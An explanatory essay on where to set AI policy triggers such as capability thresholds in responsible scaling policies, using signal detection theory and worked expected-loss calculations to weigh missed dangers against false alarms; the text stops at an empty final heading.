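# Where to Set AI Policy Triggers When Both Missed Dangers and False Alarms Are Costly

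## What a policy trigger is, and the two errors it can make

An AI policy trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that commits a company or government to a particular response once an AI system meets it. Triggers exist because rules for AI have to cover systems that nobody has built yet. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous the next generations of models will be, but with a trigger they can still agree on what will happen if a certain sign appears.

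A trigger has three parts. The *indicator* is the quantity measured, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. The *threshold* is the value of the indicator at which the trigger fires, so a lower threshold makes it fire earlier and more often. The *agreed response* is what the company or government has committed to do when the trigger fires, such as holding back a release until stronger safeguards are ready.

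The European Union's AI Act contains a simple trigger. The indicator is the amount of computation used to train a model, the threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the response is a legal presumption that the model presents systemic risk. This trigger would be unreliable even if operations were counted perfectly, because computation is only a proxy for capability, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it. General test scores have the same weakness. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), some systems might have dangerous abilities in one area while doing badly on broad benchmarks.

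### A worked case: advice on building weapons

Holden Karnofsky works through a fuller example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The worry is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so multiply the number of people able to make one. By Karnofsky's rough threshold, a model has this dangerous capability if its advice would give someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

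Under the agreed response, the developer may deploy such a model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the advice out of it. It must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep a copy until it can, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

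Nobody can observe that capability directly. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group, but that is plainly out of the question. Testers could instead have novices carry out similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. They could also have a human expert advise novices over a chat service in place of the model, to learn which steps people need help with. When Karnofsky wrote, most testers just gave the model questions on chemistry and biology, which is much cheaper.

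Such quizzes are easier than the task that matters, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but a model that does well may still be a bad one. Karnofsky accepts this and proposes a "buffer", so that the response begins when tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone has shown it is present. The buffer makes some alarms premature by design. Other errors come from the testing itself. A model can score too low because testers prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools, or too high because it memorised similar questions during training.

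### Where the idea came from

In September 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that developers adopt responsible scaling policies. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer states how it will catch early warning signs of dangerous capabilities and whether it is prepared to pause if its protections fall behind. Anthropic published the first such policy that month. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wanted governments to go further and adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Until such rules existed, they wrote, the major companies should publish "if-then" commitments to take specific safety measures if they found specific dangerous capabilities.

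Karnofsky's Carnegie papers state the general idea: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. He calls X a *tripwire capability*. The second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes criteria for choosing these capabilities. There should be a plausible account of how the capability would cause harm, and the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon. The safeguards should be hard to build, since a developer can simply adopt easy ones as soon as a risk looks at all likely. The potential damage should be very large; Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.

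Karnofsky's six candidates are helping novices with chemical or biological weapons, helping state weapons programmes, making mass persuasion much cheaper, raising mid-level state hackers to the standard of the best intelligence services, finding software vulnerabilities much faster, and automating AI research. He presents the list as a sketch, without in-depth cost-benefit analysis. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies such commitments bind.

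The idea spread quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies by December 2025, nine of which include capability thresholds, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess theirs. According to Karnofsky, if-then commitments appeal partly because they are a compromise. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can expect safeguards soon, and people who doubt such capabilities will ever arrive can expect little burden beyond the tests. This compromise depends on the trigger being accurate. If it keeps firing at harmless models, the doubters bear the burden of unnecessary safeguards, and if it misses a dangerous model, the people who were worried don't get the safeguards they expected.

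### Four outcomes

A model either poses the danger in question or does not, and the trigger either fires or does not, which leaves four possibilities.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger fires in time** | Hit: safeguards go up where they are needed | False alarm: safeguards and delay buy nothing |
| **The trigger does not fire** | Miss: the danger arrives unopposed | Correct silence: people get the model without delay |

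The scheme comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers have since used it to study decisions about radar signals, medical diagnoses, child welfare and policing, as *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) recounts. The theory starts with two overlapping distributions of evidence, one for harmless cases and one for dangerous cases, and a single threshold that applies to both. Harmless cases above the threshold are false alarms, and dangerous cases below it are misses. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. As long as the distributions overlap, no threshold can eliminate both errors.

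Signal detection theory, as used in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), also distinguishes a detector's sensitivity, which is how well it tells the two kinds of case apart, from its response bias, which is how readily it sounds the alarm. This distinction matters for policy when a company complains of constant false alarms. The company may have a poor test, in which case moving the threshold will only exchange false alarms for misses. Or it may have a good test with the threshold in the wrong place, which is easy to fix.

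### What each error costs

Misses are worst where nobody can undo the harm. Once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, anyone who has them can remove the safeguards, and no one can recall the weights. Karnofsky uses pandemics to illustrate the possible scale of harm in the weapons case, citing an estimate that Covid-19 cut world economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues add that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They judge, without a calculation, that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

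The most obvious harm from a false alarm is that patients, researchers and businesses have to wait for a harmless model or get a restricted version. Karnofsky counts this harm in full, and says that mitigations should prevent more expected damage than they cause, including the damage from delaying or restricting beneficial uses. False alarms can also waste effort on safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, and that research on future problems may produce safeguards that prove disproportionate or unnecessary. It still rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible harm is severe.

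False alarms also damage credibility. A developer that holds back a harmless model while its rivals sell theirs has a reason to loosen the trigger before the next test, and a regulator who has raised a false alarm will probably find it harder to convince people of the next warning. Misses damage credibility too, because people trust the tests less after a dangerous model passes them. Safeguards take money and time even after a hit, but then they protect against a real danger.

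The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between the two errors the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The standard of proof a government demands is itself a threshold, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that setting it too high leads to systematic neglect of some risks. It cites the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect industry. These cases show that interested parties can push a threshold up, but not how often a lower threshold would have caused false alarms, because debates over false alarms are not held up as lessons.

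### Why an alarm that comes too late is a miss

A trigger prevents harm only if someone carries out the response and the response works before the harm occurs. The *response time* is the time from when the trigger fires until the protective measure works. The *lead time* is the time from when the trigger fires until the danger arrives. Suppose a developer needs nine months to secure its weights against a capable thief, and the thief strikes six months after the trigger fires. The developer loses the weights even though the alarm was correct, so in practice this is a miss.

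*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the response into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and notes that late detection can keep an otherwise effective measure from being used at all. Stopping the source late may prevent further damage but doesn't undo the earlier damage. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used stock-trading tool, where a regulator may have to step in before the losses have fully materialised. If the regulator waits for better information, intervening may no longer work. The testing schedule can also use up lead time. In the theoretical model of *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), testers may notice only some time later that a system has crossed a danger line, or may never notice.

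Whether an alarm comes too late depends on how long the planned response takes. A developer can withhold a release almost at once, and an automatic limit can take effect before anyone understands the problem. Securing model weights takes much longer because it involves many separate practices, and a weakness in any one of them can leave the weights exposed. Making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests was still an unsolved research problem when Karnofsky wrote, with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date.

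### An example with numbers

Leaving time aside, three quantities determine where to set a threshold. Suppose a regulator gives every new model the same test. Harmless models score 0 on average and dangerous models score 2. In both groups, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of models score within one point of their group's average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the *separation*. Here it is 2, which makes the test useful but far from perfect.

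The *base rate* is the probability that a model is dangerous before anyone looks at its score. The *loss ratio* is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. Suppose the base rate is one in ten, a false alarm loses 1 unit, a miss loses 50, and a correct decision loses nothing, so the loss ratio is 50. Safeguards cause some loss even when they are needed, but the units count only the loss beyond what the right decision would have caused. All these numbers are invented, and the base rate and loss ratio for real AI systems are disputed.

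If the threshold is 1, halfway between the averages, and 1,000 models are tested, 84 of the 100 dangerous ones set off the trigger and 16 do not. Of the 900 harmless ones, 143 set it off and 757 do not. The error rate is about one in six in both groups, but 143 of the 227 alarms are false because harmless models are so much more common.

The 16 misses account for 800 units of loss and the 143 false alarms for 143, or about 0.94 units per model tested. A regulator who never responded would lose 5 units per model, and one who imposed the safeguards on every model without testing would lose 0.9. At these stakes, the seemingly fair halfway threshold does slightly worse than imposing the safeguards on every model. *Removable Defects* (2026) makes the general point, in discussing when an automated system should hand over a task, that the right threshold depends on the loss from each kind of error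 and has to change when the stakes do.

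## The threshold that minimises expected loss

The test in the example can do much better with a threshold other than the halfway value of 1. To choose it, the regulator needs to know how probable danger must be before acting is worthwhile, and then which score corresponds to that probability.

### From the two losses to a rule

Suppose a model's score has just come in. The posterior probability, *q*, is the probability that the model is dangerous given that score. If the trigger fires, the regulator loses 1 unit when the model is in fact harmless, so firing has an expected loss of 1 − *q*. If the trigger stays silent, the regulator loses *R* units when the model is dangerous, where *R* is the loss ratio, so silence has an expected loss of *qR*. Firing is better whenever *qR* is larger than 1 − *q*, which rearranges to

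*q* > 1 / (1 + *R*)

With a loss ratio of 50, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. The regulator should impose safeguards even on a model that is 97% likely to be harmless, because one miss causes as much loss as 50 false alarms. If the two errors cause equal losses, the cut-off is 50%.

Doctors face the same choice. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) imagine a radiologist who orders further tests when the estimated probability of breast cancer passes 5%. In their illustration, this catches 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarms 20 of every 100 women without cancer. A 2% cut-off catches 95 and falsely alarms 50. They leave the choice to an analysis of costs and benefits. Under the formula, a 5% cut-off is right if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 2% cut-off is right if it is 49 times as bad.

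The test score changes the probability of danger through the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as common that score is among dangerous models as among harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger (the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger) after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9. A score of 2, the average for dangerous models, is 7.4 times as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones, so it raises the odds to 7.4 to 9. That is a 45% probability of danger, so a model with this score is still slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

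A probability cut-off of 1/(1 + *R*) is the same as odds of 1 to *R*. Writing *p* for the base rate and dividing by the starting odds turns the rule into a condition on the score alone. The trigger should fire when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) / *R*

In the example, the right-hand side is 9/50, or 0.18, so the regulator should fire the trigger even at a score that is five times as common among harmless models as among dangerous ones.

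Kaivanto (2025) derives the same condition for AI regulation in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, an economics working paper from Lancaster University. He starts from four costs, one for each combination of whether the danger is real and whether regulators intervene. As in the example, he measures each error by its extra cost over the right decision.

### The rule on the trade-off curve

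The *trade-off curve*, also called the ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom-left corner, where the trigger never fires, to the top-right corner, where it always fires. A better test's curve bows further towards the top left.

Swets and colleagues measure a test's accuracy by the area under this curve, which equals the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen dangerous model higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The area is 50% for a useless test and 92% for the test in the example, which has a separation of 2.

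The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold that produces that point. Lowering the threshold slightly flags a few more dangerous models and a few more harmless ones. The likelihood ratio at that score is the added share of all dangerous models divided by the added share of all harmless ones. The curve is steep at strict thresholds, where lowering the threshold raises the hit rate much more than the false alarm rate, and nearly flat at lenient ones.

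Expected loss per model in the example is 5 × (1 − hit rate) + 0.9 × (false-alarm rate). The 5 is the base rate times the loss from a miss, and the 0.9 is the share of harmless models times the loss from a false alarm. All combinations of hit rate and false-alarm rate with the same expected loss lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.9/5, which is 0.18 again. Lines nearer the top-left corner mean smaller losses, so the best achievable line is the one closest to that corner that still touches the curve. It is tangent to the curve at a single point, where the curve's slope is also 0.18.

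Suppose the regulator starts at a threshold of 1 and lowers it until the false-alarm rate has risen by one percentage point. Among 1,000 models, this means 9 more false alarms, which add 9 units of loss. The slope of the curve there is 1, so the hit rate also rises by about one point, which catches one more dangerous model and avoids 50 units of loss. The regulator should keep lowering the threshold until the slope falls to 0.18. At that point, lowering it enough to add another 9 false alarms catches on average only 0.18 of a dangerous model, which avoids 9 units of loss. Any further lowering adds more loss than it avoids.

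### The best threshold in the example

When scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the best threshold has an exact formula. The likelihood ratio at score *x* is then exp(*d*′*x* − *d*′²/2), where *d*′ is the separation. Setting this equal to the cut-off and taking logarithms gives

*x*\* = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) · ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *R*]

The first term is the point halfway between the two averages. The second lowers the threshold when misses cause large losses or danger is common, and raises it when false alarms cause large losses or danger is rare. In the example the threshold is 1 + ½ ln 0.18, or 0.14, barely above the average score of a harmless model.

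At this threshold the trigger catches 97% of dangerous models and fires at 44% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 models it fires 496 times, and 399 of those alarms, about four in five, are false. The expected loss is 0.56 units per model, against 0.90 for always firing and 5.0 for never firing. Choosing this threshold over the halfway one means accepting 256 more false alarms to avoid about 13 misses.

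With this test, four in five alarms are false even at the threshold that minimises expected loss. Most people who had to live with the trigger would think it was broken, but a regulator who raised the threshold because of their complaints would increase the expected loss.

If a miss caused the same loss as a false alarm, the best threshold would be 2.10, and the trigger would catch only 46% of dangerous models. A regulator who tries to minimise the total number of mistakes is in effect using this threshold. If a miss actually causes a loss of 50, this threshold produces an expected loss of 2.7, three times the loss from always firing the trigger.

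The threshold depends on the logarithm of the loss ratio, so large changes in the ratio move it only moderately. Raising the ratio tenfold lowers the threshold by 1.15 points when the separation is 2. The shift is twice as large when the separation is 1, because the regulator has less reason to depart from what the costs and the base rate already favour when the test is weak. With a separation of 1 and everything else unchanged, the best threshold is −1.21, and the trigger fires at 89% of harmless models. The expected loss is then 0.87 units per model, only 0.03 less than if the trigger always fired.

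### Why a fixed false-alarm rate does worse

Scientists usually choose thresholds differently, by fixing the false-alarm rate in advance, most often at 5%, and accepting whatever hit rate results. Neyman and Pearson (1933) developed the theory behind this in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They asked which test catches the most true cases for a given false-alarm rate, and their answer is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. This test raises an alarm at the scores that bring the most hits per false alarm. Any other test with the same false-alarm rate replaces some of those scores with ones that bring fewer hits per false alarm, so it catches fewer true cases.

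Their method and the loss-minimising rule therefore rank scores in the same order and differ only in where the cut-off goes. Neyman and Pearson left that choice to judgement rather than mathematics, writing that the balance "must be left to the investigator". They compared it to a court deciding whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one, which depends on the punishment and on the danger to the public.

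The 5% level became a habit for reasons unrelated to costs. As Kaivanto recounts, the statistician Ronald Fisher called it "convenient" in 1925 and, to save space, printed tables that listed only a few levels. Neyman and Pearson, influenced by those tables, adopted the 5% level. By 1950 Neyman was teaching that false alarms are the more important error to avoid.

Applied to the example, a 5% false-alarm rate means a threshold of 1.64.

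| Threshold rule | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fire | none | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Smallest expected loss | 0.14 | 97% | 44% | 0.56 |
| Halfway between the averages | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 0.94 |
| 5% false-alarm rate | 1.64 | 64% | 5% | 1.85 |
| Best if both errors cost the same | 2.10 | 46% | 2% | 2.71 |
| Never fire | none | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |

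The 5% rule loses about twice as much as imposing safeguards on everyone. Solving the formula for the loss ratio shows that the rule would be best only if a miss were about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The same calculation works for any cap. A regulator who insists on catching 99% of dangerous models is acting as if a miss were about 128 times as bad as a false alarm. A cap can still make sense when the number of responses is strictly limited, for instance because only a few laboratories can run the follow-up tests. But any cap implies a loss ratio, even if the regulator doesn't state it.

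Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, recommended using decision analysis to pick a threshold that suits the situation and purpose. Eight years later, Swets and colleagues found that few people had evaluated methods for choosing the best threshold, though their own analyses suggested large gains. They measured thresholds by the slope of the trade-off curve and put those seen in practice between about 5 (strict) and about 1/5 (lenient). The best threshold in the example, 0.18, is slightly more lenient than that range.

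### Red, amber and green zones

Kaivanto uses this theory to ask whether the precautionary principle and the innovation principle, two rival slogans in AI policy, really conflict. Each has several versions, and he counts more than twenty definitions of the precautionary principle alone. His model covers only the weak versions of both.

The weak precautionary principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. A European industry forum proposed the innovation principle, under which lawmakers should fully assess and address how their rules affect innovation. Kaivanto reads this as a demand to count the benefits that people lose when a regulator wrongly blocks a technology. Under his weak innovation principle, which mirrors the Rio text, a regulator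 may let a technology go ahead without full certainty about its benefits and harms.

Stronger versions treat some values as beyond any trade-off, which amounts to giving one error an infinite cost. The formula then sets the threshold at plus or minus infinity regardless of the evidence, so the two principles do contradict each other. Kaivanto excludes infinite costs as inconsistent with standard decision theory. *The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, 2014) puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky action, but only where the harm could be systemic and end in total, irreversible ruin such as human extinction.

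Kaivanto's cost ratio divides the cost of a false alarm by the cost of a missed danger. It is the inverse of the loss ratio, so the example's loss ratio of 50 becomes 0.02. Weighting both costs by the base rate gives what he calls the expected cost ratio, which in the example is again 0.18. A smaller ratio favours intervention over leaving the technology alone.

He then divides the trade-off curve into three zones. In the red zone, the best point lies very close to the top-right corner, where almost any score would set off the trigger, so the regulator can intervene without waiting for a test result. This is his formal version of the weak precautionary principle. In the green zone, the best point lies very close to the bottom-left corner, where almost no score would set off the trigger, so the regulator can give permission at once. This is his version of the weak innovation principle. In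 the amber zone between them, the regulator waits and monitors.

With finite costs, the best point is never exactly in a corner, so Kaivanto has to define how close counts as being in one. His illustrations use a distance of 0.004 on the graph, which corresponds to a tolerance of less than 0.3% for a score that lands on the unexpected side of the threshold. At the example's base rate of one in ten, that distance gives the boundaries below.

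| Separation | Area under the curve | Green if the loss ratio is below | Red if the loss ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 0.006 | 13,400 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.38 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 2.1 | 39 |
| 0 | 50% | 9 | 9 |

With a separation of 2, the regulator's loss ratio of 50 is well inside the amber zone, and a miss would have to be 13,400 times as bad as a false alarm before testing became pointless. With a separation of 0.5, the same loss ratio is in the red zone. The case for taking precautions without waiting for evidence therefore depends heavily on how poor the available evidence is.

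The last row is Kaivanto's result for zero separation. If harmless and dangerous models have the same distribution of scores, the likelihood ratio is 1 at every score, so the test cannot affect the decision and there is no amber zone. The regulator should always intervene if the expected cost ratio is below 1 (a loss ratio above 9 in the example) and never intervene if it is above 1.

Kaivanto uses this result to explain polarisation. People who do not trust the science behave as if the separation were zero, so even a modest disagreement about costs leads them to opposite extremes. Suppose one group believes a miss costs 5 times as much as a false alarm and another believes it costs 50 times as much. If both trust the test in the example, their best thresholds are 1.29 and 0.14, and they disagree about roughly a third of models. If neither trusts it, the first group wants no models restricted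 and the second wants all of them restricted. Kaivanto deduces this explanation from the model and does not test it against public opinion.

Kaivanto's zones have two weaknesses as a guide to action. The distance of 0.004 is arbitrary, and widening it to 0.1 would lower the start of the red zone in the first row from 13,400 to about 860. Describing amber as "wait and monitor" is also too mild for much of the zone. At a loss ratio of 500 and a separation of 2, the best trigger fires on 86% of all models, yet his boundaries still count this as amber. For setting triggers, it is more useful to read amber as the cases where a test result could change the decision, which is what makes a trigger worth having.

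The costs in the model depend on the particular intervention, so regulators must specify a precaution before they can judge whether it is justified, a step that policy debates often skip. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. The replacements did less damage to the ozone layer, but they cost more, some proved toxic to laboratory animals, and they add to global warming. Such side effects raise the cost of a false alarm and reduce the benefit of a hit, and both changes move the best point away from the red zone. Where several interventions qualify for the red zone, the regulator should compare total costs and benefits and choose the one with the highest net benefit, provided it is positive. Kaivanto would also count the lost chance to decide later with better evidence as part of the cost of a miss.

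### Whether anyone can estimate the costs

Kaivanto's main application is the *regulatory sandbox*, in which a firm tries out a new product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months. The small scale keeps error costs low, which holds the decision in the amber zone while both sides learn what the real costs are. But he concludes that the approach fails for general-purpose models, because their uses are open-ended and include misuse by careless users, criminals, and criminals who have taken over other people's accounts. Nobody can list all the possible interventions and error costs, so the formula lacks its inputs. He writes that if sandboxes can work for such models, they need a different theory. Most AI triggers apply to general-purpose models, so this objection would extend well beyond sandboxes.

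How much this matters depends first on how accurate the cost estimates have to be. Suppose the regulator sets its threshold for a loss ratio of 50 and the true ratio turns out to be different.

| True loss ratio | Loss with the threshold for 50 | Smallest possible loss | Loss from always firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
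| 500 | 1.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Misjudging the cost ratio by a factor of two in either direction raises the expected loss by only about 8%, so the regulator doesn't need precise costs. An error by a factor of ten is serious, especially if the regulator underestimates the ratio. The extra loss is 0.2 units per model if the true ratio is 5, but nearly 1.2 units if it is 500, in which case the regulator would have done better to skip the test and impose safeguards on everyone.

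A regulator who is uncertain about the cost of a miss should use the average cost in the formula, because expected loss rises linearly with that cost. If costs of 5, 50 and 500 are equally likely, the average is 185 and the best threshold is −0.51. The expected loss is then 0.74, compared with 0.98 for a regulator who uses the middle value of 50 and 0.90 for one who always fires the trigger.

Kaivanto's objection still applies, however, because averages depend heavily on the worst cases. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance that a miss costs ten million times as much as a false alarm raises the average above 10,000, and the threshold drops until the trigger fires at nearly everything. No record of past accidents can show whether that one-in-a-thousand figure is reasonable. Kaivanto expects opposing interest groups to fight over every number in the model, including the costs, the separation and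 the tolerance that defines the zones.

His own principle of estimating losses one intervention at a time partly solves this problem. A regulator can set a trigger for one danger and one response without knowing the total harm from every possible misuse of a model. Karnofsky's weapons trigger concerns a single kind of harm, and past pandemics give at least a rough range for its size. The loss from a false alarm depends on how broad the response is. A filter that wrongly blocks some questions about dangerous pathogens mostly inconveniences biologists, and a regulator could estimate the loss by surveying laboratories. Withholding the whole model deprives every user of every benefit, so the estimate must again cover an open-ended list of uses.

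Another approach is to limit the loss from a missed danger instead of estimating it. *Removable Defects* recommends this for automated systems, arguing that past data are least reliable about how often rare disasters happen. Its design caps how much a system can spend, so a mistake has a known maximum cost. Gradual release could similarly limit the loss from a model offered through a company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it. It would not work for a model whose weights are public, because nobody can recall them.

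## Setting the threshold when the chance of danger is unknown

The formula for the best threshold requires the base rate of dangerous models, which was assumed to be one in ten in the example. Regulators can look up a base rate for many decisions, but nobody has records that would give one for the harms that AI triggers are meant to prevent.

### Why nobody agrees on the base rate

Preventive medicine has usable base rates. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) cites an American guideline under which doctors consider a preventive drug once a patient's predicted chance of invasive breast cancer in the next five years passes 1.66%. The cut-off is debatable, but the prediction comes from a statistical model estimated on past cases.

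Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the chance of AI causing human extinction can't be estimated the way other risks are. Insurers predict car accidents from earlier accidents among similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they can use physics to extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past events, and nobody has a reliable model of how technology and governance will develop.

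That leaves judgement, which a forecaster's track record does little to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare risks can therefore have an excellent record. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when a large survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad, their answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

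Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to find reference classes for extinction from superhuman AI. One is the effect of a much more intelligent species, such as humans, on other species, of which 6.7% go extinct by his weighted average. Another is the known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovae, which gives about 0.005%. Past inventions that looked threatening give about 4%, but that figure depends heavily on his starting assumptions because no invention has yet wiped out humanity. Overall, he puts the probability of extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

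Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side answers the other's class with a more convenient one. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. This defence is fair, but the exercise doesn't give a regulator a number to put in the formula.

Some of the disagreement over the chance of danger arises because people are estimating different things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that two estimates may differ because they assume different time horizons, safeguards or definitions of the outcome. A trigger needs a narrower figure, the chance that a model of the kind being tested poses one particular danger if nobody responds. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay shows why the last condition matters. If people would certainly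 deflect an approaching asteroid, the forecast chance of disaster is near zero, but only because people would act, so the forecast is no reason to cancel the deflection. Likewise, a forecast that already counts on safeguards is too low to use in deciding whether to impose them.

### How far the base rate moves the threshold

The base rate appears in the formula as the logarithm of the odds against danger, divided by the separation *d*′. Multiplying the odds of danger by ten lowers the best threshold by ln 10 / *d*′, or about 2.3/*d*′. When danger is rare, a tenfold change in the odds is nearly the same as a tenfold change in the base rate.

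With the separation of 2 and the loss ratio of 50 from the example, the results are:

| Base rate | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.34 | 74% | 9% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 97% | 44% | 0.56 |
| 30% | −0.53 | 99% | 70% | 0.58 |

Two regulators who agree about the test and about the costs can thus disagree about whether to restrict 9% or 70% of harmless models.

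A weaker test makes this much worse. With a separation of 0.5, a tenfold change in the odds moves the threshold by 4.6 points, which is more than the range in which nearly all scores fall. At a base rate of 1%, the best trigger flags 5% of harmless models and 13% of dangerous ones. At a base rate of 10%, it flags 99.9% of harmless models. In both cases, the decision depends almost entirely on what the regulator believed before the test. Better tests therefore reduce the effect of disagreement about the base rate, even if experts never resolve it.

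### Why a single decision needs only the average

A regulator who is unsure of the base rate might expect to need a special rule for that uncertainty. For one decision, they don't. For a fixed threshold *x* and base rate *p*, the expected loss is

*L*(*x*, *p*) = *pR* × (1 − hit rate) + (1 − *p*) × (false-alarm rate)

The hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on the threshold and not on *p*, so the loss is a straight line in *p*. Suppose the regulator gives probability *w* to a base rate of *p*₁ and 1 − *w* to *p*₂. Then the expected loss is

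*wL*(*x*, *p*₁) + (1 − *w*)*L*(*x*, *p*₂) = *L*(*x*, *wp*₁ + (1 − *w*)*p*₂)

At every threshold, the expected loss over the possible base rates equals the loss at their average, so the same threshold is best for both. A regulator who thinks base rates of 1% and 19% are equally likely should choose the same threshold as one who is certain the rate is 10%.

The average has to be the arithmetic mean, which matters when estimates vary widely. Freitas-Groff's 6.7% for species extinctions is a weighted arithmetic mean, and the weighted geometric mean of the same figures is 0.5%. In the example, these would give thresholds of 0.36 and 1.67. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that the AI researchers' answers in the survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which would give thresholds of 0.52 and −0.13. These figures concern extinction, not the danger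 of a tested model, so the thresholds only illustrate how much the choice of average can change the result. A regulator should use a survey's mean only if they think each respondent is equally likely to be right.

This result no longer holds if the regulator can learn the base rate from test scores. Suppose the base rate is either 1% or 19%, and the regulator will test 1,000 models. About 28 will score above 2 if the base rate is 1%, and about 113 if it is 19%. The regulator can therefore identify the base rate without confirming that any particular model is dangerous, then move the threshold to 1.34 if the rate is 1% or −0.23 if it is 19%. Knowing the base rate lowers the average loss from 0.56 to 0.41 units per model. A regulator already certain that the base rate was 10% would have nothing to learn about it. This method requires many models and a known separation between the scores of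 safe and dangerous ones, but frontier AI developers release few models.

It also fails for people who dislike unknown odds. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People are indifferent between betting on red and black, but for either colour they would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability can explain this, because red and black in the second urn would both have to be less likely than one half, yet their probabilities must sum to one.

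Averaging also doesn't settle where to set the threshold when several people share the decision. If one committee member believes the chance of danger is 1% and another believes it is 30%, the average of 15.5% matches neither belief, and weighting them equally is itself a decision about how much each view counts. Equal weights give a threshold of −0.11. Compared with their own preferred thresholds, the first member expects to lose 0.33 units per model and the second only 0.07.

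### What a wrong guess costs

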